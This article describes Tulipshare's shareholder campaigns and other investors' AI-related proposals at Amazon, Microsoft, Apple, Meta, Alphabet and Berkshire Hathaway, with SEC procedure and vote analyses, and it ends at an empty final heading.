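# Tulipshare and investor pressure on technology companies over AI

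## How Tulipshare began and how a small shareholder gets a vote, 2021 to 2024

Tulipshare is a London investment company that buys small stakes in large US companies and files shareholder proposals there. A shareholder proposal, also called a resolution, is a request that a shareholder puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Most are non-binding, so a board can ignore even one that wins. Investors still file them because a high vote shows directors that many shareholders are unhappy, and directors who ignore it may face votes against their re-election. In recent years some investors have used proposals to question technology companies about artificial intelligence. Tulipshare took up warehouses, plastic bottles and phone repairs before it turned to that subject.

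Antoine Argouges, a French entrepreneur, incorporated Tulipshare in September 2020. He told Good Money Guide that he had worked for the dating companies Match.com, Badoo and Bumble, and had built Lumen, a dating app for people over 50 that a private equity firm bought. Irritated by funds sold as ethical, he then looked up what rights a share carries. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has regulated the platform since April 2021, and it launched to the public that July, according to City A.M.'s *Bottom-up ESG*. Argouges had $1 million in early funding at that point. In December 2021 the venture investors Eurazeo, Speedinvest and Frst led a further $10.8 million round, UKTN's *Activist retail investment platform Tulipshare raises $10.8m* reported.

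### The brokerage, the pledge and the fund

Tulipshare's first service was a brokerage for people in the UK. Customers could invest as little as £1 in a US stock, and every stock on the app was tied to a campaign. Buying Amazon shares, for example, meant backing better warehouse conditions. Customers gave up their shareholder rights so that Tulipshare could exercise them together.

The company relied on commission for its income, at a time when rival apps charged none. Finder's *Tulipshare review* lists a fee of 7 per cent on trades up to $50, falling in steps to 0.5 per cent from $1,000, plus up to 0.75 per cent for currency conversion. Argouges put the average commission at about 7 per cent. If both figures describe the same period, nearly every order was for $50 or less. The company had about 5,000 investors by then, and one $50 order from each would bring in $17,500, a small part of the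 cost of employing the 30 staff he said he had hired.

The second service, "Pledge Your Share", was for people anywhere in the world who held US shares through another broker. Tulipshare planned to open it by the end of March 2023, according to FF News' *Fintech Startup Tulipshare Launches Global Platform to Boost Retail Investor AGM Turnout*. Users would pledge their shares to a campaign, and before the annual meeting Tulipshare would send them alerts and explain how to vote. The shares stayed with the users' brokers, and users still had to cast their votes themselves.

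In 2023 Tulipshare also set up a private fund in Delaware. According to papers that the US Securities and Exchange Commission published with a letter to Amazon (SEC, 2025), Tulipshare Capital LLC manages the fund for a fee based on each investor's balance, a sister company acts as general partner, and Tulipshare Ltd in London owns both companies.

Tulipshare Ltd was still an active company in February 2026, according to Endole's *Tulipshare Ltd*, a copy of UK company records. At the end of 2024 it had three employees, down from twelve a year earlier. Its cash in the bank had fallen by 90 per cent to about £84,000, though its net assets were still close to £1 million. A related company, Tulipshare Securities Limited, has dissolved. By 2025 Tulipshare was filing proposals through its fund. The company records don't show whether the £1 brokerage still takes orders.

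### From a filing to a ballot

Tulipshare's proposals depend on Rule 14a-8, the US securities rule that determines when a company must include a shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before the annual meeting. To qualify, a shareholder must have owned at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one, and must keep them until the meeting. The proposal and the argument for it together may not exceed 500 words. In late 2026 the SEC was planning to rescind the rule.

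Tulipshare's filing for Amazon's 2025 meeting shows what happens next and how it can go wrong. Constance Ricketts, Tulipshare's director of stewardship, emailed the proposal on 12 December 2024 and offered times for a call, as the rule requires. A company then has 14 days to point out defects in the paperwork, and the proponent has 14 days to fix them. Amazon's lawyers wrote on 23 December that the proposal was too long and that they had no proof that the fund owned Amazon stock or that Tulipshare Capital could act for it. Tulipshare replied on 6 January, a day before the deadline, with a shorter text and a letter from its broker confirming that the fund had held more than $25,000 of Amazon stock since November 2023. It also enclosed an authorisation letter, but the letter described the wrong proposal, one about executive pay.

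A company that wants to keep a proposal off the ballot must give the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before it files its proxy statement. Through the 2025 season, companies usually did this with a no-action request, which asked SEC staff to agree not to object. The rule lists thirteen substantive grounds for exclusion, besides the procedural ones. A company can argue, for example, that the proposal concerns its ordinary business, that it has already done what the proposal asks, or that another shareholder submitted much the same proposal first. Amazon argued that Tulipshare Capital had not proved its authority, and later added the ordinary-business ground. SEC staff rejected both arguments in April 2025.

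A company may exclude a repeat proposal if shareholders have voted on substantially the same subject within the past five calendar years, most recently within the past three, and support in the latest vote was too low. The minimum is 5 per cent if there has been one vote, 15 per cent after two, and 25 per cent after three or more.

### What pooling can and cannot do

City A.M. reported at Tulipshare's launch in 2021 that its customers had together put $32,000 into Apple, enough to pass the $25,000 threshold for a proposal once they had held the shares for a year. Their combined holding does not qualify under the current rule. The SEC amended Rule 14a-8 in September 2020, and for meetings from January 2022 onwards shareholders may not add their holdings together to reach the threshold.

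Tulipshare filed its first Amazon proposal in December 2021 on behalf of one investor, Thomas Dadashi Tazehozi, according to correspondence published by the SEC (2022). The rule requires at least a year of ownership, so he must have owned his shares since December 2020 or earlier, before trading on Tulipshare began around May 2021. Argouges later said that "we had $39,000 of stock" behind the proposal, but other customers' shares did not count towards Tazehozi's eligibility to file. The fund avoids this problem because a limited partnership counts as a single shareholder, however many people invest in it.

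Tulipshare therefore pooled shareholder power in a looser sense than the early publicity suggested. The votes had to come from the big institutions, but customers' commissions helped pay for the campaigns, and Argouges told Good Money Guide that a community of small investors could get access to newspapers and investor relations departments that one rich investor could not.

### Proxy advisers and the independent vote

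Large institutions vote at thousands of meetings a year, and many buy advice on how to vote on each item from a proxy adviser, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) or Glass Lewis. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper Amazon.com, Inc* (2025) came out 20 days before the meeting. It covers the company's ownership, executive pay and governance, as well as every item on the ballot. Glass Lewis staff met once with Amazon and three times with proponents before publishing it. They backed three of the eight shareholder proposals, including Tulipshare's, because they thought working conditions warranted more independent scrutiny. Clients don't have to follow the advice, and most shareholders did not support Tulipshare's proposal.

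Reading the result takes some care when founders hold a lot of votes. Some companies, Alphabet and Meta among them, have dual-class shares, a structure in which some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. Suppose a founder holds 60 of 100 votes and opposes a proposal that gets 10. Support is 10 per cent overall. Without the founder's 60 votes it is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. This second figure is the independent vote:

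independent support = votes in favour ÷ (all votes cast − votes cast by founders and insiders)

In the same example, a proposal that won 30 of the 40 outside votes would still lose by 70 to 30.

The calculation assumes that the founder and other insiders voted all their shares against the proposal. That is usually a fair guess when the board opposes it, but companies publish only vote totals. The analyst also needs the founder's share of the votes cast, which can be much higher than the founder's share of the stock because many other holders never vote.

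Founders' shares affect the result even at Amazon, where every share carries one vote. Jeff Bezos, its founder, held 8.57 per cent of the stock in 2025. Tulipshare's proposal that year got 22.53 per cent of the vote, or 26 per cent excluding the founders' shares, according to *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals*, a list from the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a US investor coalition. This implies that the excluded shares made up about 13 per cent of the votes cast.

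### Apple's repair programme

Tulipshare suggested early on that it had influenced Apple. It had campaigned since its launch for customers' right to repair their own devices, and in November 2021 Apple announced that it would sell them parts and tools. EU-Startups reported that Apple's investor relations team "immediately notified" Tulipshare, a detail that UKTN attributed to Tulipshare. Argouges also said Apple had met his team twice.

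This is decent evidence that Apple knew about the campaign, but it does little to show that the campaign changed Apple's decision. Tulipshare's customers had owned their Apple shares for about six months, so they could not have used them to support a proposal before mid-2022, even if pooling had been allowed. Three other sources of pressure were each more likely to have influenced Apple than $32,000 of stock. Green Century, a US environmental fund manager, had already filed a repair proposal at Apple, which it withdrew after the announcement. The US Federal Trade Commission had voted that July to step up enforcement against manufacturers that restrict repairs, and legislators in many states had introduced repair bills.

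### The Amazon warehouse audit

Tulipshare's longest campaign asks Amazon's board to commission an independent audit of how it treats warehouse workers, including the effect of its "policies, management, performance metrics, and targets". Amazon tried to keep the first version off the 2022 ballot. Its lawyers pointed out that in 2020 SEC staff had let it exclude a Teamsters union proposal on workplace accidents as ordinary business. But in November 2021 the staff had begun to ask whether an issue had a broad effect on society. Sanford Lewis, the lawyer acting for Tazehozi, argued that Amazon, as the second-largest employer in the United States, was setting the standard for other employers' workplaces. The staff refused Amazon's request on 6 April 2022. Proponents told Reuters this meant that Amazon's investors would vote on the issue for the first time (*Amazon faces shareholder vote on treatment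 of warehouse workers*).

In the same decision, the staff let Amazon drop another proposal as a duplicate because it had reached the company eight days after Tulipshare's. In that proposal, Domini Impact Equity Fund and five co-filers, among them Dutch and Norwegian investors and an order of Benedictine sisters, had asked for an audit of Amazon's "productivity quotas" and "surveillance practices" by name.

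Tulipshare's request does not mention surveillance, software or AI, which matters for anyone who wants to see the campaign as an early vote on automated management. The connection to monitoring comes from the phrase "performance metrics" and from the supporting statements. The first statement linked Amazon's monitoring and discipline systems to muscle and joint injuries, and later versions described workers as "closely monitored". Lewis told the SEC that the request did cover the system that tracks workers' movements and penalises "time off task". Shareholders could read it that way, but the proposal that would have let them vote directly on the issue never reached the ballot.

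In May 2022 the proposal won 44 per cent of the vote. Both ISS and Glass Lewis had supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon shareholders vote down audit of warehouse work conditions* (2022). Saldanha (2024), in *Amazon is Under Pressure Over Warehouse Safety Again*, put support among independent shareholders at 53 per cent. Argouges said that Bezos himself had to block the resolution. The figures support that claim if Bezos voted against it, though a win would not have obliged Amazon to do anything.

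Tulipshare filed again for 2023, complaining that Amazon had not engaged with it, and support fell to 35 per cent, or 43 per cent of the independent vote. Jackie Cook of Morningstar Sustainalytics, a research firm, doubted that the proposal itself caused the drop. She argued that the request was essentially the same and conditions at Amazon had not obviously improved, while average support for sustainability proposals had fallen by about 10 per cent. In 2024 Tulipshare announced that it had the backing of Amundi, a European asset manager with about $2 trillion. Amundi declined to comment. The proposal won 31.2 per cent of the vote, as Governance Intelligence's *Amazon warehouse working conditions proposal gets significant backing* (2024) reported. Amazon's board called the audit "duplicative" because the company already publishes injury rates and answers to regulators. It also denied that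 workers have to meet specific productivity quotas.

The two sides disagree about whether the warehouses are getting safer, and much of the disagreement depends on the starting year. Amazon told shareholders in 2023 that its worldwide rate of recordable injuries had fallen by almost 24 per cent between the start of 2019 and the end of 2022. But in 2022 it had reported a 24 per cent fall for 2020 alone, so by its own figures the rate barely changed in the two years after 2020. According to Domini's proposal, Amazon suspended some productivity metrics in 2020 because of the pandemic.

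Tulipshare counts from 2020 and so finds very little progress: 6.6 injuries per 100 US workers that year and 6.5 in 2023, in an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions. In its last appeal for votes, Tulipshare (2025) gave a rate of 6.0 for 2024, still far from Amazon's target of halving the 2020 rate by 2025. (The report it cites for the 2024 figure dates from May 2024, so that number needs a better source.)

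Tulipshare Fund 1 LP, acting through Tulipshare Capital, filed the 2025 version. Amazon had some reason to expect a different answer from the SEC this time, because in February 2025 the staff had gone back to judging an issue's significance company by company. The staff still found that the proposal went beyond ordinary business. Support was 22.53 per cent, about half the 2022 level, according to *Report on warehouse working conditions at AMAZON.COM, INC*, an entry in the database of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment. Because this was the fourth vote on the subject and support was below 25 per cent, Amazon had a ground for excluding the same request from its annual meetings through 2028.

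## AI proposals by Arjuna Capital, Open MIC, Ekō and larger funds, 2023 and 2024

The Amazon audit addressed automated management only indirectly, but other investors soon filed proposals explicitly about AI. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, too late for shareholders to file proposals about it for the 2023 season, as Governance Intelligence's *Apple and Disney face shareholder proposals* explained. Microsoft holds its annual meeting in December, and on 7 December 2023 its shareholders were the first to vote on a proposal about AI-generated misinformation. Votes on AI at Apple, Meta and Alphabet followed within six months.

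### Who files and who has the votes

A shareholder needs only a few thousand dollars of stock to file a proposal, so the investors who file AI proposals rarely hold enough votes to decide the result.

Arjuna Capital, a US investment manager, led the misinformation proposals at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, filing on behalf of clients who own the shares. It had earlier backed a successful proposal at Microsoft that led the company to commission and publish a report on its sexual harassment policies, according to GeekWire's *Nirvana's Krist Novoselic and other Microsoft shareholders press company on AI safety*. Krist Novoselic, who played bass in Nirvana and described himself as a long-time shareholder, presented the AI proposal at Microsoft's meeting.

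Open MIC is a non-profit that works through shares owned by other investors. At Meta, it co-filed on behalf of two charitable foundations, the Marguerite Casey Foundation and the Woodcock Foundation. Much of its work came after the filing. On its campaign page, Open MIC says it lobbied asset managers and proxy advisers, and it offers sympathetic investors a guide to making the case. Arjuna and Open MIC also filed "exempt solicitations" with the SEC, which are public letters that urge other shareholders to vote a certain way without asking to vote on their behalf.

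Ekō is a campaign group with a large membership. Open MIC lists it as a co-filer at Meta, but Meta does not include it in its list of filers, which does include an individual, Mary Hawkins. Campaign groups often file through a supporter who owns shares, which may explain the difference. Ekō mainly contributed evidence. A week before Meta's 2024 meeting, it reported that Meta had approved AI-generated election advertisements that incited violence against non-Hindu voters.

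The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of trade unions in the United States, has its own investment funds, the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds. Segal Marco Advisors filed AI proposals at Apple and Disney on the funds' behalf. The federation also pressed Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Daily Maverick's *Apple investors reject call for report into company's AI use*. Each year it publishes a list of key shareholder votes and the outcomes it prefers. The 2024 list included Apple's AI proposal, along with votes on union rights at Amazon and safety at Chipotle (AFL-CIO, 2024).

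To win a high vote, these filers needed support from institutions such as Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and Legal & General, a British insurer and asset manager. In early 2024 they were Apple's eighth and tenth largest shareholders. Both publish what they expect of companies on AI, and Legal & General's baseline expectations cover governance, risk management and transparency. They can announce their votes before a meeting, which gives smaller investors time to follow.

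The California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS, the Norwegian fund and the office of the New York City Comptroller backed the Microsoft proposal, according to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*.

### The misinformation proposals

The three proposals were close copies. The first, reproduced in PRI's *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*, asked Microsoft's board for a report within a year, updated annually, on the risks to the company's business and to "public welfare" from its part in spreading or generating false information through AI. The report was also to cover any steps Microsoft planned to take and how well they worked. The Meta version asked "how it will measure the effectiveness of such efforts", which is harder to satisfy with a list of policies. The Alphabet version also covered content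 that the company's systems amplified.

The filers' financial argument was about legal liability. Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Many lawyers doubted that it would cover a chatbot's answers, because those come from the company's own product. If the lawyers were right, each company was taking on a risk it hadn't faced when hosting other people's posts. The filers added that 2024 would bring elections in the United States, India and elsewhere, and that Microsoft and Meta had recently broken up teams responsible for AI ethics. The filers were careless in places. For example, the Microsoft proposal refers to "Microsoft's ChatGPT", although OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested, made ChatGPT.

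Meta's board replied that the work was already under way and concluded that a further report was unnecessary. Meta's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) cited the company's five principles for responsible AI and a fact-checking network of more than 90 partners working in over 60 languages. It also described the visible labels and invisible watermarks on images made with Meta's own tools, and said the company would soon label AI images from other companies' tools. Alphabet's board responded similarly, according to Goldman's *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (2024). It pointed to existing risk frameworks, product policies and tools, and said the company tested its models before launch and kept fine-tuning them.

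In these replies, both companies mostly listed their activities, but the filers wanted to know whether those activities worked. Meta mentioned regular reports on how it enforces its content rules but gave no figure for how much AI-generated misinformation its systems caught or missed. Open MIC made the same complaint about Alphabet in a letter to shareholders, arguing that without established metrics nobody outside the company could judge the risk.

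The proposal won 21.16 per cent of the vote at Microsoft, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2023), the notice in which a US company reports its voting results. The trade publication Responsible Investor called this "impressive" for a first attempt. A proposal about Microsoft's data centres in countries with poor human rights records won a higher share the same day, 33.57 per cent.

The table compares the main AI votes of that first season. The last column leaves out founders and insiders, on the method described earlier.

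| Meeting | Subject | Lead filer | All votes | Independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | 21.2% | No founder block |
| Apple, February 2024 | Use of AI and ethical guidelines | AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds | 37.5% | No founder block |
| Meta, May 2024 | AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | 16.7% | 53.5% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Human rights and AI-targeted advertising | Mercy Investments | 14.5% | About 46% |
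| Alphabet, June 2024 | AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | 17.6% | 45.7% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Human rights and AI-targeted advertising | SHARE | 18.6% | About 48% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | AI principles and board oversight | Trillium | 7.4% | About 19% |

The names of the filers come from the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *2024 Tech Proposals* (2024). Open MIC calculated the 45.7 per cent figure for Alphabet. That figure and the vote totals in Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) together imply that founders and insiders cast about 61 per cent of the votes. The other two Alphabet estimates assume the same share.

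Trillium, an asset manager, won much less support for its proposal at Alphabet than the other two filers did for theirs. It wanted to tie the board's formal responsibilities to the company's AI principles, while the others asked for a report or an assessment. Shareholders seem to have been more willing to request information than to tell directors how to organise their work, although one vote isn't enough to be sure.

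Sustainalytics' *Proxy Voting Insights* (2025) examined 15 AI proposals at US companies and found average support of 30 per cent after adjustment, compared with 16 per cent for some 400 environmental and social proposals in the 2024 season.

### Was there a majority at Meta?

Open MIC announced that 53.6 per cent of Meta's independent shareholders had voted for the misinformation proposal. Its later press release, *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), gives 56.3 per cent, apparently with two digits swapped. Meta's own figures are detailed enough to check the percentage.

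According to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024), 838.8 million votes were in favour and 4,175.4 million against, which is 16.7 per cent support. Mark Zuckerberg controlled 344.5 million Class B shares with ten votes each, and just under a million ordinary shares, for a total of 3,446.1 million votes. Taking these away from the votes against leaves 729.3 million:

838.8 ÷ (838.8 + 729.3) = 53.5 per cent

Open MIC probably reached its figure by removing every Class B vote cast at the meeting, including the few that weren't Zuckerberg's, which gives 53.6 per cent.

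Here too, the vote totals nearly prove that Zuckerberg voted against the proposal. He had about four times as many votes as the proposal received, and there were only 10 million abstentions. Even if every vote in favour and every abstention had been his, he would still have cast about 2.6 billion votes against.

The claim is accurate about the votes cast but less so about Meta's independent shareholders, many of whom didn't vote. The 838.8 million votes in favour were about 38 per cent of all Class A shares, the ordinary kind that outside investors own. Open MIC also said that the majority represented $635 billion of Meta's market value. That can't be correct, because each share voted in favour would have had to be worth about $757, and Meta was trading at under $500.

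It's also hard to know how much of the vote was about AI. Five proposals won independent majorities at that meeting, and this was the narrowest. By the same calculation, about 84 per cent of independent votes were for ending the dual-class structure and 59 per cent were for a report on child safety. Some investors may have supported several proposals because they were already frustrated with Meta's governance. But independent investors did not support every proposal, and a request for a report on human rights risks outside the United States won only about 17 per cent of their votes.

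ISS probably helped as well by recommending votes for the misinformation proposals at both Meta and Alphabet. Open MIC's *Shareholders Prepare to Vote on Handling of Generative AI* (2024) reports that ISS said more disclosure by Meta would benefit shareholders and noted that the European Union was investigating whether the company had done enough to protect elections from disinformation. The European Commission was already asking Meta how it was reducing the risks of generative AI, which was similar to the proposal's request.

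### Apple's transparency report

The AFL-CIO funds asked Apple for less. Their proposal, as given in PRI's *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*, requests a "transparency report" on the company's use of AI in its business operations and disclosure of "any ethical guidelines" it had adopted. Apple could leave out proprietary information, and the request itself did not require it to adopt guidelines if it had none.

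The supporting statement was much broader. It raised discrimination in hiring, mass layoffs, privacy and faked election content, and cited the 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and performers, in which AI was an issue. The AFL-CIO also said that companies should not train AI on copyrighted work without consent and payment, or use AI to replace professional writers. An investor could disagree with all of these views and still want to see Apple's guidelines.

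In October 2023, Apple asked SEC staff to let it exclude the proposal. It argued that AI was part of virtually every product it made, so the report could cover almost all of its business, and that the request would micromanage the company. The staff refused on 3 January 2024 in a letter to Apple's lawyers (SEC, 2024). They said the proposal went beyond ordinary business, and gave Disney the same answer. At the time, the staff considered whether an issue had a broad effect on society, a test that suited a subject like AI.

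Apple then told shareholders that the report would be too broad and might expose strategic plans. The first complaint has some merit, because "use of AI in its business operations" could mean almost anything at a company like Apple. The second is weaker, since the proposal allowed Apple to withhold proprietary information.

Legal & General told the Financial Times that it had met Apple about AI and that Apple "did not commit to increasing transparency". Legal & General therefore voted against the board's advice. Norges Bank Investment Management said Apple's board should account for the social consequences of the company's products. UKTN's *UK investors push Apple for AI transparency* (2024) reported that the Scottish asset manager abrdn had also declared its support before the vote. ISS backed the proposal because Apple's guidelines did not specifically identify the risks of using AI, which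 made those risks difficult for shareholders to assess.

On 28 February 2024 the proposal won 37.53 per cent of the vote at Apple. Apple has one vote per share and no controlling founder, so the published result was already close to an independent vote. That explains why it was so much higher than the 16.7 per cent at Meta, even though Meta's independent vote was higher than Apple's. Share structure doesn't explain why Apple's result was so far above Microsoft's 21 per cent, because Microsoft doesn't have dual-class shares either.

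A more likely reason is that Apple had disclosed very little about AI. In July 2023 seven companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, had made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House, but Apple had made none. Candriam, a European asset manager, said one reason for its vote was that Apple's guidelines did not mention the harms AI could cause, while some of Apple's peers had promised to reduce them. The request was also easy to support because it asked for disclosure, which investors worried about jobs, privacy or elections could all vote for.

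Lindsey Stewart of Morningstar told ESG Investor (*Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors*) that three of Apple's largest shareholders, BlackRock, Vanguard and Berkshire Hathaway, were unlikely to have voted for the proposal. They owned about a fifth of Apple, so Stewart thought nearly half of the other shareholders' votes might have been in favour. Support among the others was about 47 per cent if all three voted against the proposal and every other share was voted, and higher if many small investors did not vote. This figure is not comparable with the independent majority at Meta, because BlackRock and Vanguard are outside investors and had as much right as Norges to decide that the report was unnecessary.

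### What the companies changed

Of the companies facing these proposals, Meta came closest to crediting shareholders with a change. In its 2024 proxy statement, it listed improvements from the past year and said many were "directly informed by shareholder engagement discussions". The list included a policy requiring political advertisers to disclose when they use AI to create or alter realistic images, video or audio. Meta had spoken to more than 50 shareholders, together representing over 40 per cent of its shares, and responsible AI was one of the topics.

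That is some evidence of influence, though Meta said "many" and did not specify which. The misinformation vote can't have produced the policy, because Meta announced the policy in late 2023 and applied it from January 2024, months before the meeting. The proposal also came too late, since it mentions the break-up of Meta's responsible AI team, which became public only after the announcement. Meta had other reasons to act, too. It had promised the White House in July 2023 that users would be able to tell when content was AI-generated, and it was preparing for elections in several of its largest markets. Nor can the vote have produced Meta's plan to label AI images in ordinary posts, because Meta had already described that plan in the proxy statement that asked shareholders to reject the proposal.

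Apple's apparent concession was a promise by chief executive Tim Cook, at the annual meeting, to disclose more about the company's plans for generative AI later in the year. The British wealth manager Rathbones, which had supported the proposal, took this as a good sign, according to Rathbones' *Apple*. But Cook had said much the same to financial analysts on an earnings call before the vote. He already had a good competitive reason to do so, as Samsung and Google were selling phones with AI features. A product announcement would also have been a poor substitute for the ethical guidelines that shareholders had asked to see.

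Microsoft's first Responsible AI Transparency Report, published in 2024 within six months of the vote, is the company document that most resembles what the filers wanted. Open MIC said the report addressed the proposal "in part" and established some AI metrics. The timing is consistent with the vote having prompted the report, but Microsoft had reason to report on its safeguards anyway, because it was among the companies that had made commitments to the White House five months before the vote. The proposal's 21 per cent support was also below the 30 per cent at which, according to the Financial Times, shareholder votes typically push US companies to act. Support at Apple was well above that level, but shareholders there got less from the company.

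On the most cautious reading, the proposal added to existing pressure on Microsoft and perhaps made the company more willing to include measurements. Arjuna, Open MIC and Ekō welcomed the report but did not think it was enough, and they filed their proposal at Microsoft again in July 2024.

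## Tulipshare's AI proposals and the votes of 2025 and 2026

Tulipshare took up AI a year later than Arjuna Capital and the AFL-CIO funds. Its first proposal explicitly about AI appears to be the one it submitted for Berkshire Hathaway's May 2025 meeting. It also filed at Meta that year and at Apple for 2026. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent of the vote in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

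### An AI committee at Berkshire Hathaway

Berkshire Hathaway is the conglomerate that Warren Buffett ran from 1965 until the end of 2025. It owns dozens of businesses outright, including the car insurer Geico and the railway BNSF, and holds shares in others, such as Apple and Amazon. Tulipshare asked it to create a committee of independent directors to address AI risks "across its own operations, portfolio companies, and new investments", as quoted in PRI's *Charter committee to address risks of AI development and deployment*. The committee would be able to meet employees, customers and suppliers, and hire outside experts. Glass Lewis noted that Berkshire was the only company outside technology and related industries to face a vote on its use of AI in 2025.

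Much of Tulipshare's case came from the 2024 Apple campaign. Tulipshare pointed out that ISS and Glass Lewis had supported the AFL-CIO funds' proposal there, and that Norges Bank and Legal & General had backed it and published expectations on AI. This showed that large investors cared about AI, but it didn't show that they wanted a committee, because the AFL-CIO funds had asked Apple for a report. A fund can expect directors to supervise AI and still let them decide how. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) says the board should normally decide which committees it needs, unless there is egregious or illegal conduct that might threaten shareholder value.

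Tulipshare's examples were a weaker part of its argument. It cited a biased hiring tool that Amazon had scrapped and false claims that Amazon's assistant, Alexa, had made about the 2020 election. Berkshire was only a shareholder in Amazon, so its directors had no authority over either product. Tulipshare gave no example from Geico, BNSF or any other business that Berkshire controls.

Tulipshare also hoped for Buffett's support. He had told shareholders in May 2024 that AI had "enormous potential for good and enormous potential for harm", and that a convincing fake of himself had made him a little nervous. Tulipshare thought those remarks meant his voting power could work in its favor, Insurance Journal reported in January 2025. But Buffett had said he knew nothing about AI, and he had routinely opposed new committees to review Berkshire's businesses.

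Berkshire put the proposal on the ballot and told shareholders to reject it. Stempel's *Berkshire Hathaway director Olson to step down, Buffett opposes shareholder proposals* reports that the board called the committee unnecessary and inconsistent with Berkshire's decentralised culture. According to Value Research's *Shareholder soapbox* (2025), the board also said that the subsidiaries already managed operational risks, including those from technology. Tulipshare had anticipated this, arguing that subsidiaries could go on running AI day to day while the committee provided "unified oversight and expertise". That answer is reasonable in principle, since a risk common to several subsidiaries may be easier to see from the parent company, but without an example of such a risk, shareholders had little reason to overrule the board.

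The proposal won 3.56 per cent. Buffett controlled 30.3 per cent of the voting power, and the share counts in InsuranceNewsNet's *Proxy Statement (Form DEF 14A)* (2025), a copy of Berkshire's own document, make it possible to estimate support among everyone else. Berkshire had 544,953 Class A shares with one vote each and about 1.34 billion Class B shares with one ten-thousandth of a vote each. That makes about 679,000 votes in total, of which Buffett had about 205,700. Berkshire's *Form 8-K* (2025) records 15,937 votes in favour and 432,061 against. If Buffett cast all his votes against:

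15,937 ÷ (15,937 + 432,061 − 205,700) = 6.6 per cent

More than nine in ten of the votes outside Buffett's holding also went against Tulipshare. Some of these shareholders were willing to oppose the board on other matters, since by the same method about 24 per cent of their votes went against the re-election of one director, Charlotte Guyman.

Tulipshare's proposal nevertheless won the most support of the seven shareholder proposals that day, just ahead of a request that Berkshire disclose how much clean energy it finances. A 2024 proposal for independent directors to oversee safety at BNSF had won 3.6 per cent, almost exactly the same share as Tulipshare's. AI seems to have made little difference to how Berkshire's shareholders voted on board oversight.

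Buffett's votes decided whether Tulipshare could try again soon. The proposal needed 5 per cent of all votes cast, including his, to be safe from exclusion as a repeat. It fell short, so Berkshire can exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject from its meetings in 2026, 2027 and 2028. This ground for exclusion would no longer apply at the spring 2029 meeting, provided that Rule 14a-8 still exists. Asking for a report instead of a committee might not avoid the exclusion. *Berkshire opposes shareholder proposal on workforce oversight, reports Buffett's pay* (Stempel, 2026) mentions one shareholder proposal in Berkshire's 2026 proxy statement, on oversight of the company's workforce.

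### Data and advertising at Meta

Tulipshare's fund also filed Proposal 14, which was only partly about AI, at Meta's 2025 meeting. According to PRI's *Report on data collection and advertising practices at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, Tulipshare wanted a public report on what data Meta collects, shares and keeps, how it obtains consent and targets advertisements, what privacy audits it carries out, and how it combines data from its apps.

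In its supporting argument, Tulipshare complained that Meta had not fully explained how AI and algorithms process people's data to create targeted advertisements, or what criteria they use. Most of the argument concerned the cost of privacy failures, including a €1.2 billion European fine and a $31.85 million settlement in Australia over Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data.

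Meta's board replied that more than 3,000 people worked mainly on privacy, that an independent assessor checked the company's programme and that users could already control how it used their data for advertising. The adviser Glass Lewis accepted that Meta disclosed a good deal, but recommended a vote for the proposal because Meta did not appear to provide all the details Tulipshare wanted. Glass Lewis thought shareholders needed those details to judge a risk that had already cost the company money. It treated the proposal mainly as a privacy matter, and referred clients to its analysis of another proposal on the same ballot for the risks of Meta's use of data in AI.

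The proposal won 10.86 per cent of the vote. If Mark Zuckerberg cast about 69 per cent of the votes, as he did in 2024, it won roughly 35 per cent of the independent vote. The nearest comparison, a 2024 request for a human rights assessment of Meta's AI-targeted advertising, won about 46 per cent of the independent vote.

### Nuclear power and the Apple proposal

For Apple's meeting in February 2026, Tulipshare requested a report on how AI and growing data-centre use might affect the company's long-term energy strategy. According to the text in PRI's *Emerging technologies impact on energy strategy at APPLE INC*, the report should also "examine the feasibility of including nuclear energy". Tulipshare said it was not advocating nuclear power. It wanted Apple to disclose how much electricity it expected AI to need, how it would secure carbon-free supplies and how it compared the options.

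Apple asked SEC staff to let it exclude the proposal, arguing that Tulipshare was trying to micromanage the company. The nuclear clause gave that argument some force, because it specified an energy source for Apple to study. A request limited to expected demand and supply would have been harder to attack.

The proposal was withdrawn, presumably by Tulipshare, and never reached a vote. Grogan-Fenn (2026), in *Apple Shareholders Stunted*, found it marked "withdrawn" on the SEC's website. PRI lists it as "omitted", which would normally mean that Apple had excluded it, but the SEC's record is better evidence because the SEC received the correspondence and PRI does not guarantee that its database is accurate or up to date. That season, the SEC agreed to Apple's exclusion of only one proposal, which wasn't Tulipshare's.

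Tulipshare's reasons for withdrawing are less clear. The National Legal and Policy Center, which also withdrew a proposal at Apple, said the company had agreed to improve some of its disclosures in return. Grogan-Fenn reports no such agreement with Tulipshare, and suggests that the SEC's decision to stop answering most exclusion requests contributed to some of the withdrawals. Tulipshare's withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that Apple conceded anything. It left Apple without an AI proposal on its ballot for the first time since 2023.

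### Training data and data centres

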